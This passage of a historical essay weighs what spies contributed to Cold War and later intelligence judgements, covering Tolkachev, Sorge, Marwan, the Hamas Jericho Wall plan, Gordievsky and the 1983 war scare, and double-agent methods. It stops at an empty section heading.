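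Washington did not warn Solidarity. Jaruzelski, by then the party leader, imposed martial law on 13 December 1981 and had thousands of people arrested. According to History News Network's *New Book Publishes Key Documents on 25th Anniversary of Crackdown on Solidarity*, this took the United States by surprise. U.S. officials had concluded earlier that year that Polish leaders would use martial law only to deter Moscow.

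In 1986 the Polish government revealed that a spy had told the Americans about the plans. A US spokesman replied that Washington had known martial law was possible but had "no definitive information as to whether or when", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Claims CIA Mole Warned U.S. of Plans to Impose Martial Law*. That is plausible for the date, because Kuklinski had left about five weeks before the crackdown and could no longer report changes, but it is a weaker excuse for being surprised at all. Kuklinski's documents did not change the outcome. A warning might have let some of Solidarity's leaders hide, or it might have brought the crackdown forward.

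### Which judgements needed an agent

Joan Bird and her husband John, also a former CIA analyst, reviewed more than 1,000 declassified documents from 1955 to 1985 to find out what human sources had contributed. Their study, Bird and Bird, in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, supports roughly this division:

| Question | Main evidence | What other sources could show |
|---|---|---|
| How many divisions the Soviet army had | Satellite photographs | Photographs gave a good count |
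| How ready the divisions were | Photographs and agents' documents | Photographs showed equipment, but not how the army would call up men |
| How Soviet generals expected to fight | Secret journals and manuals from agents | The open Soviet press revealed some of the debate |
| Whether supplies could keep up with an advance | Agents' documents from the 1970s | Photographs left large gaps |
| How an air offensive against NATO would begin | Secret journals from agents | Photographs showed the aircraft, but not the plan |

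Reasoning also helped in estimating the number of Soviet divisions. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, refused to believe an estimate that the Soviet Union could have about 225 divisions within 30 days of mobilising, because the richer United States could not afford to equip half that number. A new study found between 115 and 135 divisions, up to 45 of them skeleton units, and no basis for the 125 divisions added within a month of mobilisation in earlier estimates. McNamara had correctly inferred that the estimate was too high, but photographs supplied the better number, and Penkovsky's documents showed what the skeleton units were for.

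From Penkovsky's arrest in 1962 until 1968, the United States had no important secret source on the Soviet military, yet its estimates of Soviet ground forces improved greatly. Better satellite cameras were the main reason, although analysts kept using Penkovsky's papers to interpret the pictures. In 1969 analysts still knew little about supply and support units. The Birds credit Kuklinski and other agents with much of the later progress.

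The Birds leave out signals intelligence, so their study cannot show how much intercepts could have replaced agents. An example from the same Wilson Center meeting suggests that intercepts could sometimes have replaced them to a large extent. The US Air Force had estimated that a new Soviet bomber, the Su-24, could strike targets 1,024 nautical miles away, largely because it looked like the American F-111. That range would have put air bases in England within reach from Poland. Barry Watts, a former Air Force analyst, recalled that intercepted fuel data from test flights had already cast doubt on the estimate before the Americans obtained the Soviet flight manual. The true range was probably less than half the estimate, but Air Force intelligence officers still insisted that they knew the aircraft better than its Soviet builders and pilots did.

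### Secrets for a war that never came

Royden writes that Tolkachev's information could have meant the difference between victory and defeat in a war with the Soviet Union. A 2015 Washington Times review of a later book about Tolkachev says the information potentially saved American pilots' lives. Nobody can test either claim, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought.

The closest thing to a combat test of Tolkachev's intelligence was the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq flew many Soviet-built aircraft. Watts said that American F-15s won all 28 of their fights with enemy fighters. But he credited better equipment, airborne radar and realistic training, and any contribution from Tolkachev cannot be separated from these.

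The case that agents' secrets were decisive is therefore stronger for peacetime decisions. If the Air Force changed a fighter's electronics because of Tolkachev, he was decisive for that programme. Better estimates of Warsaw Pact forces in the 1970s also led NATO to strengthen its anti-tank defences, but those estimates drew on satellites as well as agents.

The evidence for the benefits comes almost entirely from the CIA and its customers. Royden quotes from files that remain classified, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the five-year figure. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, claimed that Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for it in the 1950s, had saved the Pentagon at least $500 million in research. The Birds repeat this claim without a calculation to support it. They say that, in their opinion, the reporting helped keep the peace at a bearable cost.

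### How the agents were lost

In April 1983 security officers at Tolkachev's institute asked for a list of everyone who knew about a target-recognition system he had just described to the CIA. He burned his spy equipment and money, and for several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in, but the investigators did not identify him as the source.

That same month the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee it had briefed on Tolkachev to prepare him for a posting in Moscow. Howard is believed to have sold what he knew to the KGB in 1984 or 1985. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name in 1985. On 13 June the CIA saw the agreed signal, an open window in Tolkachev's flat, and sent an officer to meet him. More than a dozen KGB men were waiting in the bushes. The KGB had probably arrested Tolkachev already, and the Soviet Union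 executed him in 1986.

The CIA lost most of its important Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986, many of them through Ames. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, came under suspicion in the same period but escaped. Vetrov was an exception. He went to prison after stabbing his mistress and killing a man, and the KGB discovered his spying later.

Tolkachev's documents remained useful after his death. In 1980 the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least eight to ten years to replace the technology he had revealed, even if it discovered his spying. American specialists were still working through his papers around 1990.

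## Decisions to attack: spy warnings that were received and doubted

A decision to go to war can change within hours, whereas an air force needs years to replace its radars. Only a few people know of the decision, and they can postpone the attack or call it off until the first shot, as Warsaw Pact leaders apparently did over Poland in December 1980. The only sure way to test a reported attack date is to wait for it, and even a true report can look false if the date passes without an attack.

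Several governments have therefore known about a coming attack, in the sense that the report was in their files, without believing it.

### Barbarossa, 1941

On 18 December 1940 Hitler signed the directive for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union. He wanted preparations finished by 15 May 1941, and later set the attack for 22 June.

Soviet intelligence's sources in Berlin included Harro Schulze-Boysen, an air ministry officer, and Arvid Harnack, an economics ministry official. Leopold Trepper, who ran a Soviet spy network in western Europe, recalled in a memoir excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Red Orchestra* that Schulze-Boysen reported early in 1941 on plans to bomb Leningrad, Kiev and Vyborg. Trepper also claimed that Richard Sorge sent Moscow a copy of Hitler's directive. This is hard to believe, because the German high command made only nine copies and Sorge was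 in Tokyo.

Sorge was a German journalist and Nazi Party member who worked part-time as a press officer in the German embassy in Tokyo. He was also an officer of Soviet military intelligence. In May 1941 he reported that Germany might attack the Soviet Union at the end of the month, but also that the danger might pass for that year. On 1 June he gave a date of about 15 June, which a Lieutenant Colonel Scholl had brought from Berlin for the ambassador, Eugen Ott. According to HistoryNet, Sorge's superiors marked the message "Suspicious" and put it with the telegrams they thought were provocations. His last message before the invasion said only that Ott thought war was inevitable, although popular accounts claim that Sorge named 22 June.

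Stalin had scores of such warnings by then. According to an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare, at least fourteen specific dates for the attack had passed by 21 June, including 6 April, 20 April and 20 May. Some of the sources may have been right when they reported, because Hitler's timetable did slip, but Stalin had no way to tell a postponed attack from an invented one. Kirill Anderson, a Russian historian interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says the Soviet leadership knew that Germany was preparing for war and was making its own preparations. The doubt was about when Germany would attack, and Stalin's own agencies sometimes contradicted each other.

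Germany could not hide some three million soldiers, so it offered false reasons for their presence. One was that they were training out of reach of British bombers for an invasion of Britain. Another was that Hitler meant to frighten Stalin into handing over grain, oil or territory, and would present an ultimatum before he attacked. The Soviet station in Berlin heard the second story from sources including a Latvian journalist it trusted, who was working for the Germans. As in Zlotnick's imaginary border crisis, reports of arriving divisions were as consistent with extortion as with invasion.

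Stalin also doubted the warnings because he did not think Hitler would start a second war before finishing the one with Britain. Britain had an obvious interest in dragging him into the fighting, so he almost entirely discounted Churchill's warnings. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, knew what Stalin thought and in March dismissed most talk of a spring attack as British or perhaps German disinformation. When the Berlin sources reported in mid-June that Germany was ready and could strike at any time, Stalin wrote an obscenity on the page and called Schulze-Boysen a "disinformer".

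Stalin's doubts about any one invasion date were defensible, but his refusal to take precautions is much harder to defend, because dispersing aircraft and manning the border defences did not require knowing the date. He feared that such measures would provoke Hitler, and he approved only a limited alert, late on 21 June, which reached many units after the bombing had begun. *Richard Sorge* (Oleson, 2024) describes how the army, whose leadership Stalin had already purged, then crumbled under the assault. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground.

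Sorge's next reports had a better reception. Moscow badly needed to know whether Japan would attack from the east while the Germans advanced from the west. Sorge's best source was Hotsumi Ozaki, a journalist close to the prime minister's advisers. In mid-September, Sorge reported that Japan would not attack that year. Japanese police arrested both men in October, and Japan hanged them in 1944.

Sorge's September report probably made it easier for Stalin to send some divisions west sooner, but nobody has shown that Moscow would have fallen without it. The report is usually credited with freeing the Siberian divisions that saved the city, but Stalin had begun moving troops west from the Far East months earlier. He also kept a large army facing Japan throughout the war, which he would hardly have done if he had staked everything on Sorge. The approach of winter made a Japanese attack less likely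 each week as well. For decades historians knew Sorge's work mainly from Japanese police and court files. *Richard Sorge and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941* (Shimizu, 2022) explains that Russian releases since about the end of the Soviet Union have let them read the telegrams that reached Moscow.

### Yom Kippur, 1973

Israeli military intelligence firmly assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could hit Israel's air bases and missiles that could threaten its cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept". Much of it was based on espionage. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat, had given the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, documents that set out Egypt's conditions. The documents were accurate at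 the time. In October 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, but the analysts kept applying the old conditions.

Marwan also warned of attacks that never came. In the spring of 1973 he reported that Egypt would attack in May. The army went on alert and called up some reservists, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was very unlikely. When no attack came, Zeira's standing rose, and the false alarm made the next warning harder to believe.

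An invented example shows how much past false alarms should count against a new warning. Suppose an officer sees a 5 per cent chance of war this month. The source would report a real attack nine times in ten, but has also raised the alarm in two of the last ten quiet months. A new warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and raises the probability of war to about 19 per cent. The officer is right to think war unlikely, but mobilising is still worthwhile if being caught unprepared would do more than about five times as much harm as mobilising. For Israel in 1973, it would have done far more than that.

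Late on 5 October Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, towards sunset. The message reached Israel's leaders before dawn. Soviet families had been hurrying out of Egypt and Syria, and aerial photographs had shown a huge build-up along the Suez Canal, so the army was already on high alert. But it had not called up its reserves, which made up most of its strength.

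The attack began at about two in the afternoon, about four hours earlier than the Israelis expected, and caught many of the tanks near the canal out of position. Even so, the warning had led Golda Meir, the prime minister, to approve a large call-up that morning, though she refused to strike first. Reserve tank crews began reaching the Golan Heights that night, while the Syrians were close to breaking through. If they had arrived a few hours later, Israel might have lost the Heights, at least for a time. Bard notes in *The Israel-Hamas War* that experts who compare 1973 with 2023 say the difference is that in 1973 Israel had word of the attack in time to mobilise.

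Whether Marwan meant to help is still disputed. In September 2025 Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation by Ronen Bergman, based on unpublished intelligence files, which concluded that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* summarises the case. Bergman found that from late August Marwan attended the meetings where Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, settled the plan and chose 6 October. He then gave the Israelis other dates or told them there would be no war, and his final warning was vague and late. The Mossad called the findings "baseless".

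In *A Question of Loyalty*, Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the war, had already examined the arguments that the spy was a double agent and found them groundless. The Mossad's historical department reached the same verdict in its own book, but Israeli observers quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War* described that book as an exercise in praising the agency. Military intelligence also has an interest in the question, because its officers look better if a brilliant Egyptian deception fooled them than if they ignored a genuine spy.

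Marwan's final warning is the strongest evidence against the theory that he was a double agent. Egypt would have gained more if he had stayed silent, because Israel's reserves would have remained at home for at least several more hours. A controlled agent might have warned late to protect his reputation, but the warning did serious harm to the attackers, much of it to Syria. His presence at the August meetings would be the hardest thing for his defenders to explain. If he knew the date for five weeks and withheld it, an innocent explanation is difficult to find.

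### Hamas's plan for 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had had their plan for years. Roni Numa, a retired general who is investigating the army's handling of the plan on its behalf, said that Hamas's intentions had been "placed at our doorstep", according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026).

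Israeli intelligence found a rough version of Hamas's attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, in 2018, and a detailed one in May 2022. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, had prepared for a surprise attack by several dozen men at six to eight points. The plan was for a much bigger attack, and most senior officers took it as a guide to the force Hamas hoped to build one day. The operations staff discussed it twice in 2022. Nobody told Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, that the plan existed until after the attack.

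The officers' disbelief rested on the assumptions that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting and that it lacked the means for a large attack (Hanauer and Connell 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). A few junior analysts disagreed. One of them, a non-commissioned officer in the army's signals intelligence unit identified in the press only by an initial, had watched Hamas rehearse the plan and warned that the plan was no longer just on paper. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called this a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she tried again in late September 2023, he put off the discussion until after the autumn holidays.

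Israel had the plan but did not know whether or when Hamas would carry it out. Evidence captured during the war suggests that Hamas came close to launching the attack at least twice, in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, and Israeli intelligence noticed neither occasion. The clues on the last night were ambiguous. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), citing the findings of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reports that Hamas gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards, but that it had activated a similar number a year earlier and nothing had followed. The Shin Bet discounted the cards for that reason. One harmless precedent was a weak reason to do so, especially for analysts who already had the plan. At 4:30 a.m. the agency's chief held an emergency meeting and sent a small team south, expecting at worst a kidnapping raid.

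Israel's inquiries disagree about how much better spying would have helped. The Shin Bet admits that it had too few agents in Gaza. According to its summary, published by Israel National News, this was because the territory was closed and a botched operation in Khan Yunis in 2018 had damaged its network. But a panel under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's own investigations and in November 2025 denied that information had been lacking. It said that professional analysis of what the army already held could have produced a warning. Hanauer and Connell think that Israel would probably have prevented or contained the attack if its leaders had acted on the information they had.

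All these accounts come from the intelligence services themselves or from outsiders without access to their files. On the third anniversary of the October 7 attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, critics told Helm (2026) that the longer Israel waited, the more likely evidence was to disappear.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

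The United States and Britain correctly warned for months that Russia would invade Ukraine. Anyone with satellite pictures could see the troops at the border, but not whether Vladimir Putin would order them to invade. Former American intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself and thought it more likely that it had intercepted other people's messages. An invasion on that scale needs thousands of officers, and there were more conversations to intercept as each one passed on instructions.

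Most European services saw the same troops but expected a limited attack or none, a former vice president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalls in Ukrinform's *Former vice president of Germany's BND*. The BND's head, Bruno Kahl, later said his service had been confident of a large invasion two weeks beforehand. But on 16 February it told a parliamentary committee that Russia had not yet given the order, and Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began. French military intelligence reasoned that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Putin had better options.

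The French were right about how expensive an invasion would be. Many of the experts who expected the invasion also expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, and CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls their judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality". So some of the doubters understood the military prospects better than those who believed the warning, but they wrongly predicted Putin's decision because he did not share their estimate. Sherman Kent's board had made the same mistake about Khrushchev in 1962.

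*Western Blind Spot* (2025), a study by the Dutch research centre HCSS, draws on interviews with 44 senior officials in five countries and at NATO about why they had misjudged Russia. It lists seven biases, including the assumption that Russia would weigh costs as a Western government would, and a reluctance to accept a threat that discredited years of diplomacy. The interviews took place three years after the invasion of Ukraine, so the answers may reflect hindsight, and a list of seven biases can explain almost any error. Officials also had a fair reason for caution, because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq in 2003.

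Although publishing the warnings did not stop Putin from attacking, it spoiled several pretexts Russia might have used and helped the allies respond together once the war began.

### Signals, noise and better access

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave the standard account of such failures in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, yet the attack on Hawaii came as a surprise. She called clues to a particular danger "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise", and she thought the Americans had enough signals but far too much noise. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, when everyone knows which danger was real, but beforehand they compete with equally plausible signs of attacks elsewhere, or of no attack.

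The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that nobody can eliminate these failures. He found that leaders who would not believe a warning had usually done more harm than collectors who missed one, and that each remedy creates new problems. If a service lowers its threshold for warning, it raises more false alarms, and its readers stop paying attention. If it appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, the objections become routine and easy to ignore. In Israel in September 2023, for example, special teams set up to challenge the army's assumptions about Hamas largely agreed with those assumptions.

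Noise is arguably a problem mainly for services that watch from outside. A spy in the room when Hamas's commanders chose the date could have distinguished an attack from an exercise. Israel could not have done so from SIM card activity, however many cards it detected. The 2022 warnings about Ukraine support this argument, since the governments with the best access to Russian communications were among the first to be convinced that Russia would invade.

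A spy's access does not fully explain whether a warning was believed. Marwan had as much access as any spy could hope for, yet Israeli military intelligence doubted him until the last night before the war. Schulze-Boysen was doubted too, although he worked inside the German air ministry. In 2022 several eastern European governments took the threat of a Russian invasion seriously early on without reading Russian messages on the American scale. They differed from Paris and Berlin mostly in what they already believed about Moscow.

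An intelligence service can also reduce its own access. Numa was shocked to learn that serious people in Israeli intelligence had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Some useful information was also already available. Senior officers who read the Jericho Wall plan in the year before the attack did not know that colleagues had found its core in 2018. People familiar with Numa's inquiry told Ynet that if commanders had known Hamas had been working on the plan for five or six years, they might have asked for more troops on the border, whatever they thought of its chances.

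## Beliefs and fears of an adversary: Gordievsky and the 1983 war scare

Israel could obtain a copy of Hamas's attack plan because Hamas wrote it down, but a leader may never write down his beliefs about an enemy, and no camera can photograph them. In the early 1980s Western governments wanted to know whether Soviet leaders really feared an American nuclear attack. Soviet leaders said publicly that they did, but they had a reason to pretend, because they hoped to turn Western voters against NATO's imminent deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe.

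### Gordievsky and Operation RYAN

Oleg Gordievsky began spying for Britain in 1974, while he was a KGB officer in Denmark. In June 1982 he moved to the KGB's London station as a deputy to the chief. The KGB made him chief only in 1985, shortly before recalling him to Moscow under suspicion, though many accounts date the promotion to 1983. His position in London let him read Moscow's instructions and see what his colleagues sent back.

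Many of those instructions concerned RYAN, a programme named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in March 1981 that they must not miss the enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike". The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from KGB files in Ukraine. Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982, and in February 1983 the KGB sent its station chiefs a long telegram on RYAN. Gordievsky carried London's copy out of the embassy in his pocket and handed it to his British contact, according to CrimeReads.

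According to the telegram, the matter was urgent because the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany could arrive in four to six minutes, while Soviet commanders would have roughly 20 minutes to react to missiles fired from the United States. A useful warning therefore had to come before the launch, from signs that Western leaders were deciding to attack.

The KGB told its London officers to watch for lights burning late in government offices, mass slaughter of cattle and a rise in the price of donated blood. The blood price was useless as a sign because British donors are not paid. A later catalogue, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), includes a crowded car park at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. It also includes some signs that would have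 been very important, such as crews moving nuclear weapons out of storage.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA, traces this method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin distrusted agents, so his intelligence officers looked for preparations that Germany could not fake. They reportedly watched the price of mutton, reasoning that an army bound for Russia would need sheepskin coats and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with meat. Hitler expected to win before winter, so he did not prepare for one.

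### How the reports fed the fear

Gordievsky never believed that the West was planning an attack. In his account, the London station ignored the RYAN questions until it became clear that Moscow was serious. Stations then had to report alarming information even if their officers doubted it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war scare, Gordievsky later thought that some of the reports London sent in the summer of 1983 might have fed the alarm. Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, recalled that RYAN material went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

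Officers abroad knew that a lit window usually meant a busy ministry, but their readers in Moscow saw only that several stations had reported lit windows. The reports looked like independent evidence of danger, but the stations had sent them because Moscow had asked them all the same question.

A long enough list of indicators will also produce false alarms by chance. The KGB and its allies eventually settled on 292 indicators. If each had only a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a peacetime fortnight, about six would appear every fortnight on average.

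Officers in allied services also did this work without believing in it. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called it "a burdensome waste of time", yet he set up a situation centre where staff watched for the signs day and night.

### Able Archer 83

Several events in 1983 made Soviet officials more nervous. In the spring, American naval aircraft probably flew over a Soviet-held island during a huge Pacific exercise. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and President Ronald Reagan called the attack "an act of barbarism".

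In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs practised the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. The staffs simulated their first nuclear strikes on 9 November and, according to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), more on the morning of the 11th.

Parts of the exercise were new that year. A British report of March 1984, which the National Security Archive (2025) quotes, mentions changed message formats and a simulated rise from normal readiness through several stages of alert. But the White House had kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was a rehearsal.

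Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its stations an urgent telegram reporting, wrongly, that American bases had gone on alert. The telegram gave several possible explanations, including that the countdown to a surprise attack had begun. He did not include it among the RYAN papers he published in 1991, and historians have not found it in the archives.

There is better evidence for what the Soviet air force did. Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, described it in a memorandum of January 1989. American intercepts showed that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes, a total of at least 108 aircraft if every regiment obeyed. Soviet air units in Poland also went on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of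 nuclear weapons". Ordinary flying stopped, but American warning staff did not notice for about a week.

When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert, Perroots advised waiting because the evidence was insufficient. The intercept report about nuclear preparations did not appear until December, and Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything.

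Perroots had not seen Gordievsky's reports when he gave his advice, and Gordievsky did not know about the air force's alert. These facts count against a popular version of the story, in which Gordievsky's timely warning stopped the crisis from getting out of control.

### What reached Thatcher and Reagan

Gordievsky told the British that parts of the Soviet leadership had an almost paranoid fear of an American first strike. Britain passed some of his reporting to Washington, and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, apparently used it to urge Reagan to soften his tone. Fischer's account of her part relies on journalists and other writers rather than British files. Thatcher publicly called for better relations with Moscow in a speech in Washington on 29 September 1983. The speech came weeks before Able Archer, so it may reflect Gordievsky's reporting on RYAN but not his reporting on the exercise.

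The evidence on Reagan is contradictory. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Fischer quotes an account that reports based on Gordievsky's information reached the White House within a few weeks of the exercise. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, dismissed them as Soviet scare tactics. Early in 1984 Reagan read a longer CIA survey, based partly on Gordievsky, and asked McFarlane, "Do you suppose they really believe that?" In another passage, published by the National Security Archive, Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and said he wanted to discuss it face to face.

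In 1988 McFarlane gave a different account. As he remembered it, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or faking, and saw neither as a reason to change course. He said Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984 was part of a plan to rebuild American strength first and negotiate later.

The diary is the better guide to what Reagan thought in November 1983, because he wrote it at the time, while McFarlane was recalling conversations from about five years earlier. But the entry does not mention Gordievsky or Able Archer, and Reagan may have written it before any report on the exercise reached him. Fischer thinks the coming election was probably the main reason Reagan softened his tone. Gordievsky's reports seem to have strengthened a view Reagan was already forming, and nobody has identified a decision he would have made differently without them.

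### The dispute over the evidence

American intelligence agencies examined the war scare in two estimates, in May and August 1984. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that most of the talk of war was propaganda. They pointed out that Moscow had raised the readiness of only some air units, and would hardly have stopped there if it expected a nuclear attack. The analysts admitted, though, that they were unsure how the Politburo saw the United States and had not compared Soviet moves in detail with the NATO moves that might have prompted them.

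Gordievsky escaped to Britain in the summer of 1985, and a fuller report with KGB documents reached a restricted circle in Washington that October. Even then a senior American expert told him that RYAN had been a deception by the Soviet leadership.

Perroots's memorandum, sent just before he retired, led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, to reopen the question. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews and reported in February 1990. They found that the 1984 estimates had understated the danger, and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". In their view, the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit instead of giving the president more than one possible explanation and the risk of each. The analysts had also never specified what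 precautions a frightened Soviet Union would take, so they could not tell whether the alerts they saw were too small to be a sign of fear.

This is a sound criticism of the method, but it does not settle what Soviet leaders believed. The board relied partly on information that nobody in Washington had in 1984, and it conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

The National Security Archive obtained the board's report in 2015 after a 12-year effort. The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in 2021, then quietly removed it and related papers from its official history. The department cited court rulings that upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum but did not order anyone to withdraw the published text.

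Most of these papers record what Americans and Britons thought the Soviets believed. For *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and found little sign of panic. East German officers knew the script of Able Archer in advance, and the Czechoslovak military report gave the exercise little more than a page. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be taken. Miles therefore describes RYAN as an unfinished research project in using computers to analyse intelligence, which no leader would have trusted as grounds for war.

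He adds that the Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency session over the Korean airliner. The Soviet air alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise entered its nuclear phase. Commanders who feared an attack would have kept their aircraft ready. Miles argues that the story of a near-war comes from Gordievsky's recollections, which later writers repeated.

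Moscow also had better evidence than lit windows. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. If these accounts are right, access to NATO's secrets helped contain the alarm that RYAN encouraged.

Miles argues convincingly that no Soviet leader came close to ordering a strike. The National Security Archive, which maintains that the war scare was real, had already conceded in 2018 that there was no evidence of an imminent launch. But the unfinished computer system does not rule out fear, because KGB officers were already answering the RYAN questionnaire by hand. Many of Miles's Soviet witnesses were also speaking long afterwards, and generals are often reluctant to admit that they panicked. The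 best Kremlin and KGB files remain closed, so the lack of evidence of a scare in East Berlin and Prague is only indirect evidence about Moscow.

The National Security Archive's strongest Soviet document is a February 1984 article in a confidential General Staff journal. It described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had said much the same publicly in *Pravda* in November 1983. An officer writing for other officers had less reason to posture, though he might still have been repeating his minister's view.

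The two sides often cite the same witnesses. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Miles takes this as proof that Andropov understood American caution. The National Security Archive points to the words "Maybe I am wrong", which came a few sentences later, and concludes that he thought an attack at least possible. Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer, recalled that his forces went on combat alert during the exercise but that commanders knew it was an exercise.

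### Orders and beliefs

Gordievsky's credibility matters less to this dispute than it might seem, because nobody has seriously challenged the RYAN telegrams. They prove that the KGB ordered its officers to look for signs of a nuclear attack, which no Western analyst could have deduced. Gordievsky did make some bad mistakes, including a false lead that helped send eight British servicemen to trial, and Fischer suspects him of exaggerating the danger of Able Archer.

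The orders are weaker evidence of what Andropov believed. A leader who expected an attack would almost certainly have given them, but one who thought an attack very unlikely might have done so too, because he remembered 1941 or because a foreign threat helped him win the generals' support. Gordievsky told his British debriefers that the alarm might have been a political ploy inside the Kremlin. If a fearful leader would order such a watch 95 times in 100 and a merely cautious one 50 times, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and an analyst who had put the chance of real fear at 10 per cent should raise it only to about 17 per cent.

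In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, judged that Soviet leaders were very nervous about how far the balance of power might shift against them in five to ten years, but not very nervous about war in the near future. Miles found a similar view in the records of a Warsaw Pact defence ministers' meeting of November 1983. An analyst could have reached Matlock's conclusion from diplomacy and published speeches.

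Gordievsky could report what the KGB had been told to fear, which was only indirect evidence of what its leaders believed. People who had talked to Andropov in private were better placed to know his beliefs, but even they disagreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who thought a surprise attack could come at any moment. Mikhail Gorbachev, Andropov's protégé, said that Able Archer had never come up.

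## False sources under enemy control: double agents and deceived analysts

Oleg Gordievsky could carry a KGB telegram out of the London embassy because the KGB did not know that he worked for Britain. If it had found out and kept quiet, it could have chosen which telegrams he carried. An agent, unlike a calculation, can also change sides, and his reports may look the same afterwards.

### How a service builds a controlled channel

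A controlled channel is a source whose reports the adversary chooses. The usual example is a double agent, who pretends to work for one service while its opponent controls him. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 article in the CIA's in-house journal, explains where double agents come from. Some are spies who volunteer to change sides, some are captured spies who cooperate under threat, and others are provocateurs, whose own service sends them to the enemy with an offer to spy. Begoum excludes people who invent reports on their own, because no service directs them.

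The controlling service first gives the agent true information to pass to the enemy. Begoum calls this build-up material, and it is meant to raise the agent's standing so that the enemy will accept a false report later. The material has to survive checking without doing much harm, so it is often trivial, out of date or already known to the enemy. It also has to be something the agent could plausibly have learned. Begoum warns against leading the enemy to want more than the service can keep supplying "without giving away too much".

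A service running a double agent saves the important lie for when it will do the most good. It may get only one chance, since the enemy is unlikely to keep trusting an agent who has misled them about an invasion. Meanwhile, the service needs to know whether the enemy believes him. Begoum describes planting information through a double agent and observing the enemy's reaction through other operations.

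### What a report is worth if the source may be controlled

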